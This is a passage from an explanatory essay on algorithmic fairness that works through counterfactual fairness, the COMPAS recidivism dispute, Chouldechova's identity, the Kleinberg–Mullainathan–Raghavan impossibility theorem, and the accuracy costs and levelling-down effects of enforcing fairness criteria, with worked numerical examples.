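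That result depends on the causal model being right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data generally cannot show whether the model is right, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Castro calls it improbable that race and sex have no effect on what students know about law. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to compare with the actual one.

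The criterion is also closely related to statistical parity. If aggression is equally common in every group and prices depend only on aggression, every group faces the same range of prices. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are basically equivalent, since any algorithm that satisfies statistical parity needs only a trivial change to be counterfactually fair. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), rejects the equivalence. The need for even a trivial change is a reason to treat the criteria as distinct. An insurer that overcharges the safest tenth of drivers in one group and the most dangerous tenth in the other can satisfy statistical parity, even though many drivers would pay a different price if their race were different.

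Castro also doubts that fairness always requires the criterion. Suppose an internship requires applicants to pass an accurate Spanish test, and everyone has had the chance to study the language. A non-Hispanic applicant who never studied it fails, but might have passed if she had grown up in a Hispanic family. The test is counterfactually unfair, yet it seems a reasonable way to choose an intern. Kusner and colleagues mention versions of the criterion that allow some causal routes from the protected trait to the decision and forbid others. Such a version could permit the language test, but someone has to decide which routes are acceptable, because the causal diagram doesn't show this.

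### Can race and sex be isolated?

To change someone's race in a diagram and keep other things fixed, an analyst must be able to separate race from those other things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the usual diagrams draw this boundary in the wrong place. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better, but they had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The standard diagram has a direct arrow from sex to admission and an indirect path through choice of department. An analyst who counts only the direct arrow as discrimination will hold the department fixed and find little or no discrimination.

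This method assumes modularity, meaning that we can change one causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. They compare it with being Catholic. Going to Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism would have without them. Similarly, they argue, "math is a male-y thing", and such associations are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. On their view, asking how Berkeley would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men is asking about a society in which sex has a different meaning.

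Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and may be wrong, but it lacks the special seriousness of sex discrimination because earlobes don't affect people's standing in society. They infer that sex must consist partly of the social patterns that make it matter. That inference is open to question, because a pattern of disadvantage could be a reason to protect a trait without being part of the trait.

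Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) replies to a similar argument in Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018). Weinberger observes that many experiments on discrimination change a signal of race rather than race itself. In the best-known one, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. The names mattered as evidence of race, so the researchers left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American but which people in a survey did not perceive that way.

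Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to see whether the price rises, but could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Social convention makes authenticity valuable, yet authenticity is different from the label. Race could likewise be a social status and be distinct from the signals people use to detect it. He adds that if race could not be a cause, the law could not distinguish an employer who rejects someone because of race from one who simply dislikes the applicant.

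He concedes that the method sometimes fails. Academics restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one. This doesn't prove that sex made no difference, because people may react differently to a man who smiles a lot. But if the actor should smile less, perhaps his voice and posture should change too, and it becomes unclear what the test should hold fixed.

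Weinberger's reply works well for a single decision by someone who detects race through a few signals. It gives less support to counterfactual fairness, which may require estimating the grades a student would have had after living a whole life as a member of another race. Weinberger says we usually don't want to know this when we ask why an employer rejected someone. His method is also hard to apply to a blind model that receives no names. An auditor would have to decide whether a college or a postcode counts as a signal of race, which brings back the dispute about proxies.

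In a later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that tests of discrimination are possible but argue that they need a theory of what race is and of what fair treatment requires. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to build a theory of what race is into the causal model. They treat race as a summary of more specific facts, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. If a trained bird pecks at anything red, the colour causes the pecking, even though nobody can change red to blue without also changing the shade. Changing someone's race in the model likewise means changing some of the facts that make it up, and the analyst has to say which ones.

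This removes the formal obstacle but doesn't settle which facts count as part of race. If a person's neighbourhood is part of their race, a lender that uses postcodes is acting on race itself. If it is only a result of race, the lender is acting on something that race helped to cause, and whether that is unfair is a separate question.

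## Why can a risk score not be calibrated and have equal error rates at once?

Unlike unawareness and counterfactual fairness, which concern what goes into a decision, calibration and equal error rates concern how well scores and decisions match what people later do. In 2016, ProPublica and Northpointe examined the same COMPAS records and reached opposite conclusions about whether the tool was fair. Within months, researchers proved that no realistic tool could have met both sides' criteria, because rearrest was more common in one group than in the other.

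### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant separate scores for the risk of a new offence, of a violent offence and of missing a court date. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), which Northpointe issued under its newer trading name, equivant, disputes the common claim that 137 questionnaire items feed into the risk score. It says most of these items describe a defendant's needs and play no part in that score.

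ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes the test behind the accusation of bias. The journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to court records up to 1 April 2016, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They defined a recidivist as anyone booked into jail for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people of all races and counted anyone with a medium or high score as flagged.

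| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Positives (rearrested) | 1,901: 1,369 flagged, 532 not | 966: 505 flagged, 461 not |
| Negatives (not rearrested) | 1,795: 805 flagged, 990 not | 1,488: 349 flagged, 1,139 not |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Both sides could find support in these counts. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, or 45% of the Black defendants who were not recorded as reoffending. The corresponding figure for white defendants was 23%, and ProPublica objected to this gap. But the same 805 people were 37% of all the Black defendants COMPAS flagged, compared with 41% for white defendants, so by that measure a flag was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

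Northpointe defended its scores with the second kind of comparison. ProPublica answered that this comparison reflected the view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

Three criminal justice researchers from outside the company wrote a sharper reply. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), reanalysed ProPublica's records for 5,278 Black and white defendants and compared rearrest rates within each risk category:

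| COMPAS category | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Once the score was known, race did not significantly improve the prediction. Flores and colleagues also calculated the AUC, a standard measure of how often a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants; 0.5 would be no better than chance. They concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias.

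This is good evidence that a given score meant roughly the same thing in both groups. The largest gap, among people labelled low risk, if anything favoured Black defendants, since they got that label at a somewhat higher risk. But the evidence doesn't address ProPublica's complaint. The AUC measures how well COMPAS ranks people within a group, regardless of where the threshold falls, so two groups can have the same AUC and very different false positive rates.

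Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories, and said that the usual practice is to repeat the analysis with medium counted as low. ProPublica had done this, and found a larger relative gap, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Another objection was that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scores for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. This seems right, but it applies to Broward County as much as to ProPublica, because the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Flores and colleagues were right that a higher average score for one group is not in itself evidence of bias. This follows from the definition of calibration, as the proof below shows.

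### An error in the data

The data ProPublica published in 2016 became perhaps the most widely used in the field, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported a mistake in it. Since the court records ended on 1 April 2016, nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. This wrongly added 998 recidivists to the file, which increased the total number of recidivists by about 40% and raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

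The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so the extra recidivists do not affect it. Barenstein found that the false negative rate and overall accuracy hardly changed either, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The predictive values, on which the other side relied, do change. The reply by Flores and colleagues uses the same data, so its rearrest rates are probably too high as well. Their comparison between the races is still sound if the mistake inflated both groups' rates by similar amounts.

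### Chouldechova's identity

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the numbers in the dispute are arithmetically related. For a group of N people with base rate p, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. The group has Np positives, and the decision maker flags a share 1 − FNR of them. That makes Np(1 − FNR) correct flags.
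2. The group has N(1 − p) negatives, and the decision maker flags a share FPR of them. That makes N(1 − p)FPR mistaken flags.
3. Of all the flags, a share PPV are correct and a share 1 − PPV are mistaken. The number of mistaken flags divided by the number of correct ones is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Putting the counts from the first two steps into this ratio gives N(1 − p)FPR / [Np(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV. N cancels, and solving for FPR gives the identity:

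**FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

The first factor is the odds that a member of the group is a positive. The identity holds for any yes-or-no decision that flags at least one positive, as long as the group also contains negatives. The table below checks it on groups A and B from the earlier example and on the Broward County counts.

| Group | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product = FPR |
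|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.429 | 0.84 | 36% |
| B | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.467 | 8.6% |
| Broward, Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 45% |
| Broward, white defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23% |

If two groups have different base rates, the first factor differs between them. If they also have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, the other two factors are equal, so their false positive rates must differ.

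The court in the worked example cannot equalise its error rates while keeping a positive predictive value of 70% in both groups. To match group A's false negative rate of 16%, it would have to flag about 25 of the 30 positives in group B. At a positive predictive value of 70%, it would also flag about 11 of group B's 70 negatives, a false positive rate of 15%, which is less than half of group A's 36%. Raising group B's rate to 36% would mean 25 mistaken flags. To keep the positive predictive value at 70%, the court would then have to make 59 correct flags, but group B has only 30 positives.

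In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The identity breaks this ratio into three factors that multiply together: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the difference in false negative rates, and 0.85 from the slightly higher positive predictive value for Black defendants. So even if COMPAS's predictive values and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, its false positive rate would have been 63% higher for Black defendants at these base rates.

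The link between base rate and predictive value also explains the effect of ProPublica's data error. If the base rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2% and the overall error rates stay the same, the positive predictive value must fall from about 61% to about 52%. A flag from the same tool is weaker evidence that someone will reoffend in a population where fewer people do.

There are two exceptions. If the decision maker flags none of the positives, the false negative rate is 100% in both groups, and the false positive rates can also be equal. If every flag is correct, both false positive rates are zero, and the false negative rates can also be equal. The second exception does not require perfect prediction, because a court that detained only people certain to be rearrested could meet the conditions while missing half of the positives in each group.

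### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity applies to decisions, while calibration is a property of the risk scores behind them. We therefore need a separate theorem to show that calibration itself conflicts with treating positives alike across groups and negatives alike across groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider any method that sorts people into sets and gives everyone in a set the same score. They ask it to meet three conditions:

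- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, of the people with score s, a share s are positives.
- **Balance for the negative class.** The average score of negatives is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** The average score of positives is the same in both groups.

The two balance conditions are versions of equal error rates for scores. If either fails, people with the same outcome get higher scores on average in one group than in the other. The theorem is that a method can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the two groups have the same base rate.

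The proof starts from calibration, which means that if ten people in a group have a score of 0.7, seven of them are positives. Their scores also add up to seven. The same holds at every other score, so the whole group's scores add up to its number of positives. The group's average score is therefore its base rate, p, so a calibrated score has to be higher on average for the group with the higher base rate.

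Now let x be the average score of negatives and y the average score of positives. A share 1 − p of the group are negatives and a share p are positives, so the average score of the whole group is also (1 − p)x + py. Setting the two expressions equal gives

**(1 − p)x + py = p.**

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so this equation has to hold for two different values of p. It can be rewritten as

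x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If y is less than 1, the right-hand side changes with p, so x cannot be the same in both groups. They can have the same x only if y is 1, which makes x equal to 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive must then have a score of exactly 1 and every negative a score of exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

In the worked example, the score is calibrated and the base rates are 50% and 30%, so the averages cannot all match.

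| | Base rate p | Average score of negatives, x | Average score of positives, y | (1 − p)x + py |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.19 + 0.31 = 0.50 |
| Group B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.17 + 0.13 = 0.30 |

Changing group B's scores until its averages were also 0.38 and 0.62 would remove the difference. But the average score in group B would then be 0.7 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.62, or about 0.45. Only 30% of the group are positives, so the new scores would overstate its risk by about 15 percentage points, and a judge could no longer read them as probabilities.

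When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions. Giving everyone the shared base rate as their score does so, but it doesn't distinguish between people. A more informative score may not meet all three. For example, two groups could both have base rates of 50%, with group A's scores in the first and a score of 0.5 for everyone in the second. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but negatives average 0.38 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. This imbalance arises because the score is more informative about the first group, and better data about the second might remove it.

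COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10 rather than probabilities, so they are not fully calibrated. But if each rank corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups, as Flores and colleagues found to be roughly true, replacing each rank with that rate gives a calibrated score, and the theorem applies. The theorem also explains an earlier observation by Northpointe's researchers, noted by Kleinberg and colleagues, that error rates are hard to equalise when base rates differ.

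Statistical parity also conflicts with each of the other two criteria when base rates differ. A calibrated score averages 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores. With equal error rates, the share flagged in a group with base rate p is FPR + p × (1 − FNR − FPR). This share can be the same at two different base rates only if 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means the decision maker flags positives and negatives at the same rate, as does the judge in the earlier example who rolls a die.

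### When the criteria hold only approximately

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the impossibility theorem, because nobody expects a real score to meet any of the three conditions exactly. If a score comes close to meeting all three, then either prediction must be close to perfect or the base rates must be close to equal. The approximation in that conclusion tightens as the score gets closer to meeting the conditions. Stated this way, the theorem does not give a simple rule for how close is close enough.

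Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, supply one. For a calibrated score, their result comes from an equation that follows from writing out the calibration condition for both groups and subtracting:

**(p_A − p_B) × (x_A + 1 − y_A) = (1 − p_B) × (x_A − x_B) + p_B × (y_A − y_B)**

The left side is the difference in base rates times a measure of the score's error in group A: how far negatives score above 0 on average, plus how far positives score below 1 on average. The right side is the sum of the two gaps between the groups, weighted by the shares of negatives and positives in group B. In the worked example, the left side is 0.2 × 0.76 and the right side is 0.7 × 0.137 + 0.3 × 0.187, and both equal 0.152.

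The equation shows how accurate a score must be to keep the gaps within a given tolerance. Suppose a regulator accepts gaps of up to 0.05 in both averages. The right side is then at most 0.05, so the measure of error can be at most 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. In group A, negatives must therefore average 0.125 or less and positives 0.875 or more. The court's score, with averages of 0.38 and 0.62, falls far short. But if the base rates were 50% and 45%, the same tolerance would allow an error of up to 1, which every calibrated score satisfies. The conflict therefore grows with both the difference in base rates and the prediction error.

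The general version of the theorem also covers scores that are not calibrated. It adds a term for how much the gap between the average score and the base rate differs between the groups. The theorem's upper limit on the score's average error is proportional to the tolerances, so halving every tolerance also halves that limit.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, ask a related question. If a score has to violate some of the conditions, how much violation is there in total? They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, so that it may be too high for one group and too low for the other. For such a score they prove that

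**imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.**

The terms are as follows:

- Imbalance is the gap between the groups in the average score of negatives plus the gap for positives. Each gap has a weight that is larger when the outcome is common and when both groups are well represented among the people who have it.
- Miscalibration is the gap between the groups in the share of positives among people with the same score, weighted in a similar way and added up over all scores.
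- Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, where a positive counts as 1 and a negative as 0.
- The difference in group share is the proportion of all positives who belong to the first group minus the proportion of all negatives who do.

For groups A and B, the mean squared error is 0.18. Group A contains 50 of the 80 positives and 50 of the 120 negatives, and these shares differ by 0.208. Multiplying that difference by the mean squared error gives 0.0375 for the right side. On the left side, miscalibration is zero, the negatives contribute 0.0200 and the positives contribute 0.0175, which also add up to 0.0375.

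Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget". If two scores for the same people are equally accurate in this sense, the total is the same for both, and one can have less imbalance only by having more miscalibration. A more accurate score has a smaller total, so Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, contrary to the common view that one must be traded for the other. In their tests on the COMPAS data, the total shrank as they gave their models more information, while methods designed to reduce one violation tended to increase another.

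They also give a version for yes-or-no decisions, which can be applied to ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants. The total is 0.0263, of which 0.0147 is imbalance in error rates and 0.0116 is miscalibration. Part of the miscalibration comes from the defendants who were not flagged, of whom 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were positives. Merging the medium and high categories into one flag also adds to the miscalibration. Treated as a yes-or-no label, COMPAS therefore failed ProPublica's standard and did not fully meet Northpointe's either.

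The "budget" is a net total, because the identity adds up gaps that have a direction. A gap that hurts group A can cancel one that hurts group B, so the total can be zero even though both groups have grounds for complaint. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge this and say they do not claim that such cancelling is ethically acceptable. Their conclusion about accuracy therefore applies to the net total, and a more accurate score could still make a particular gap worse.

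### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues place no restriction on how the scores are produced, so they could come from a formula, a panel of experts or one judge's intuition. A judge who never states a probability is still subject to Chouldechova's identity, which depends only on whom she detained and which defendants are positives. Getting rid of COMPAS would not remove the conflict, though it would make it harder to see. Only data can show whether judges' decisions have larger or smaller disparities than the tool's.

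The conflict also arises regardless of why the base rates differ. In the Broward data, a positive is someone with a recorded arrest. Flores and colleagues themselves say that the difference in rearrest rates reflects both defendants' behaviour and the criminal justice system. If the police were more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the recorded base rates would differ even if both groups behaved the same way.

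Given two groups' different base rates, a calibrated but imperfect score must have some gap in error rates, but the size of the gap depends on how good the score is and where the threshold lies. Northpointe therefore could not use the theorem to show that false positive rates of 45% and 23% were the best it could do.

The theorem's balance conditions concern average scores, so a calibrated score can sometimes be combined with equal error rates in the final decision, though this has drawbacks. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is either yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case with a graded outcome in which the conflict disappears. In their example, a lender predicts what share of a loan each borrower will repay, and these shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender's model can distinguish only between borrowers in the upper and lower halves, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25.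 One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half the two groups have the same spread of outcomes. The predictions are right on average for both groups, and any two people who repay the same share get the same prediction, even though the model is far from perfect and average repayment is 70% in one group and 30% in the other.

The case is contrived, since the model has to place every borrower on the correct side of the halfway point. Elzayn and Goldin show that the impossibility holds again under two further assumptions. One is that a group's share of the population steadily rises or falls as the outcome increases. The other is that predictions never differ by more, on average, than the outcomes do. The example violates the second assumption, because two borrowers just on either side of the halfway point get very different predictions.

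Smola and Smola go further and conclude that no finite checklist can certify that a model is fair. Many fairness criteria compare averages between two groups, such as the share flagged. Smola and Smola prove that if the data can take infinitely many values, then for any finite list of such criteria there are two groups that pass every test and still differ in some way that a further test would detect. This holds even when base rates are equal. But their proof shows only that a checklist cannot certify that two groups have the same data, and most people would require much less of a fair decision. Two groups of borrowers may differ in height, for example, without giving anyone a reason to complain about their loans. Smola and Smola accept that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the application, and they leave individual and causal criteria out of their framework.

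The theorem also does not settle which of the conflicting conditions matter morally. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not mean to recommend how to resolve the conflict, although they call it "clearly crucial" for a risk tool to be calibrated. The theorem presents a moral dilemma only if violating either condition wrongs someone. If unequal error rates wrong nobody, a court can use a calibrated score without giving up anything fairness requires. If they do wrong people, a court that insists on calibrated scores will leave some defendants with a valid complaint whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

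## How much does the conflict matter in practice, and what does enforcing a criterion cost?

A court can equalize error rates across groups without recalculating anyone's score, as long as it is willing to treat the groups differently. Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes a method that takes the existing scores, sets a separate decision rule for each group, and uses a lottery where no threshold gives the right rates. This usually leads to more mistakes.

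### The cost in the worked example

In the earlier example, the court detains everyone who scores 0.7 and releases everyone who scores 0.2. Its false positive rate is 36% in group A and 8.6% in group B, and it detains 84% of A's positives and 47% of B's. To equalize these rates across the groups, it can release some of A's high scorers and detain some of B's low scorers. Let x be the false positive rate and y the share of positives the court detains.

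1. In group A, a lottery among the high scorers releases the same proportion of positives and negatives. The ratio of y to x stays at 0.84/0.36, so y = (7/3)x.
2. In group B, the court keeps detaining the high scorers and adds a share q of the low scorers. Then x = (6 + 64q)/70 and y = (14 + 16q)/30, which together give y = 5/12 + (7/12)x.
3. Both equations hold when x = 5/21 and y = 5/9.

The false positive rate is then 23.8% and the false negative rate 44.4% in both groups. To achieve this, the court releases about a third of A's high scorers and detains a sixth of B's low scorers. No rule that uses only these scores and group membership equalises both error rates with fewer mistakes.

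The table compares this rule with the current one and with the rules that meet two other criteria with the least loss. The numbers are averages over the lottery, rounded to whole people.

| Rule | Negatives detained (A, B) | Positives released (A, B) | Mistakes in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 18, 6 | 8, 16 | 48 |
| Equal error rates | 12, 17 | 22, 13 | 64 |
| Equal false positive rates only | 18, 25 | 8, 11 | 62 |
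| Statistical parity | 6, 6 | 36, 16 | 64 |

Equal error rates benefit the 20 people in group A whom the court now releases. About six of them would not be rearrested, and the other 14 would. The change harms 13 low scorers in group B who are now jailed, though about 11 of them would not have been rearrested. It also harms anyone affected by the additional reoffending, since the number of released people who are rearrested rises from 24 to 36. The number of people jailed who would not have been rearrested rises too, from 24 to 29.

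The positive predictive value is still 70% in group A but falls to 50% in group B, so detention no longer indicates the same risk in both groups. The court's decisions are also no longer consistent, because someone who scores 0.2 has no chance of detention in group A but a one in six chance in group B.

These figures give the two kinds of mistake equal weight. If a wrongful detention is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful release, the least harmful way to equalise both error rates is to release everybody.

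Statistical parity reduces accuracy about as much but affects different people. The most accurate version leaves decisions about group B unchanged and detains only 20 of A's 60 high scorers. Better predictions could eventually eliminate the loss of accuracy from equal error rates, but not the loss from parity. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, describe a proof by Zhao and Gordon that, under parity, the two groups' shares of mistakes must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. With base rates of 50% and 30%, even a court that could foresee every arrest would have to make 20 mistakes to satisfy parity.

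### How large are the costs in real data?

Critics of fairness constraints have worried most that they would lead to more crime. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that an algorithm protects the public best without such constraints, and that meeting the common fairness criteria means giving up some safety.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute this using the COMPAS data. They trained a series of models that came closer and closer to statistical parity, and another series constrained towards equal error rates. They then checked the models' labels against reoffending within two years. Their counts for 1,244 people, of whom 441 were positives, give these totals:

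| Model | Flagged | Negatives flagged | Positives not flagged | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, parity series | 300 | 90 | 231 | 321 |
| Closest to statistical parity | 23 | 3 | 421 | 424 |
| Unconstrained, error-rate series | 431 | 141 | 151 | 292 |
| Constrained towards equal error rates | 219 | 39 | 261 | 300 |

The model closest to parity flags hardly anyone and makes only 17 fewer mistakes than a rule that releases everybody. The error-rate constraint seems to lower accuracy much less, adding only eight mistakes, but it replaces about 100 wrongful flags with 110 missed positives. It lowers the false positive rate from 27% to 8% for Black defendants and from 10% to 3% for everyone else, so the rate is still more than twice as high for Black defendants.

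Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the loss of accuracy is overstated because these records count arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that is worse at predicting arrests may be no worse at predicting crime. This is a good reason not to treat each missed arrest as a crime that detention would have prevented. But they did not measure crime, so they have not shown that the parity model predicts it equally well. Over-policing of Black people also cannot easily explain why the parity model misses 47 more positives among the other defendants.

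They also cite work by Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that a prediction task almost always has several equally accurate models, some with smaller disparities than others. A developer who looks for a model with smaller disparities may be able to reduce a gap without losing accuracy. However, Elzayn and Goldin's identity implies that the score may become less well calibrated.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a popular software version of the Hardt method outside criminal justice as well. The eight evaluations used seven data sources, on subjects such as income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and school marks. Each applied the method to two or three standard models and measured the largest gap between any two groups in their share of positive predictions.

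When Narla used the method to enforce statistical parity, it narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap was above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the original gap was below 5 points. Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the method narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps.

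Accuracy losses varied just as much. On the law school data, three models closed nearly the whole gap, losing 1, 15 and 16 percentage points of accuracy. On the COMPAS and income data, no model lost more than 3.5 points. The software also switched to an objective that gives positives and negatives equal total weight, so the fairness constraint alone did not cause these losses. Dai and Xiao cite a study in which Rodolfa and colleagues reduced a disparity in missed positives on several public policy tasks, with almost no effect on the reliability of the flags.

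These studies give no general figure for how much is lost by enforcing a fairness criterion, so a decision maker has to estimate the loss in each case and decide whether it is acceptable. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that anyone who values both accuracy and fairness should rate algorithms by a weighted sum of the two. The argument does not supply the weights. In the worked example, equalizing error rates is worthwhile only if closing the gaps matters more than avoiding 16 additional mistakes per 200 people.

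### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. Philosophers call it levelling down when equality comes from making some people worse off and nobody better off.

In the first table's row for equal false positive rates, the court leaves group A's decisions unchanged and detains 30% of group B's low scorers at random, which makes the false positive rate 36% in both groups. Nineteen more people in B go to jail who would have done nothing if released, and none of the 18 people wrongly detained in A is released. The only benefit is that the court detains about five more positives.

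The court could instead lower A's rate to 8.6% by releasing about three quarters of A's high scorers. This leads to 66 mistakes rather than 62, so a court that only counts mistakes will level down. A court that considers a wrongful detention twice as bad as a wrongful release will prefer to release people in A. Both policies equalize false positive rates, so the choice between them depends on how the court weighs the harms.

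Sometimes levelling down is the only way to equalise performance. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that if one group's outcomes are inherently harder to predict, equal performance raises the overall error to at least that group's level. In the worked example, the court's present rule makes the fewest mistakes possible with the available scores, 26 in group A and 22 in group B. The court can equalise the two numbers only by making at least four more mistakes in group B.

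Narla found something similar in data from the lending platform Lending Club. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. With the constraint, the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that followed these predictions would refuse far more people at every income level, and a regulator who saw only the ratio would not notice. The change of objective may account for much of the rise in predicted defaults.

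Gaps can also narrow when a model approves more applicants from every group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study, by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, of US mortgage applications from 2019. A constrained model reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. It approved 165% more Black applicants and 6% more of everyone else. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, but accuracy here meant agreement with lenders' past decisions, so the study does not show how many of the additional borrowers would have repaid.

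A regulator could forbid levelling down by requiring that no group's error rates go up. With the scores in the worked example, that requirement would rule out any change, because the court can lower one error rate in a group only by raising the other. The court would need better information to help one group without hurting anyone.

### Ways round the theorem

The simplest way to avoid the conflict between the criteria is to accept models that meet them only approximately. Dai and Xiao report that Bell and colleagues (2023) tried this on 18 real datasets and found many that came close to meeting the conflicting criteria at once.

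Conflicting criteria are easiest to satisfy approximately when groups have similar base rates, because the conflict is then small. But a tolerance set in percentage points can still allow a large relative difference. If false positive rates are 5% in one group and 2.1% in another, they differ by less than 3 points, yet people without the predicted outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

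Another approach applies the two criteria to different things. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration of the score but equal error rates only in the final decision. They prove that a single threshold can achieve both if some rule with equal error rates meets two conditions in every group:

- Among the people it flags, the share of positives is at least as high as the threshold.
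- Among the people it does not flag, the share of positives is below the threshold.

The lottery in the worked example barely meets these conditions at a threshold of 0.5. In group A, 70% of the people it flags are positives, as are 37% of those it doesn't flag. In group B, the figures are 50% and 20%. If the court replaces each person's score with the figure for their group and lottery result, the new scores are calibrated, and a judge who detains everyone at 0.5 or above will have equal error rates in the two groups. At any higher threshold, the only way to meet the conditions is to flag nobody.

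The judge now applies one rule to everybody, but the scores themselves are now partly random. A third of the people in A who scored 0.7 now score 0.37, purely by chance. The court still makes 64 mistakes, and the positive predictive values are still 70% and 50%. The new scores stay calibrated only because a score can discard information and still be calibrated.

Reich and Vijaykumar removed the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates in this way at a threshold of 0.54. They also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. With all the data, the lender would approve 80% of the reliable payers with higher education and 66% of those without. Equalising these rates at 73% raised the lender's losses by 3%. Leaving out sensitive features instead lowered the rates to 60% and 52% and raised losses by 14%. Both groups and the lender did worse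 when the lender ignored sensitive features than when it used them to equalise approval rates for reliable payers.

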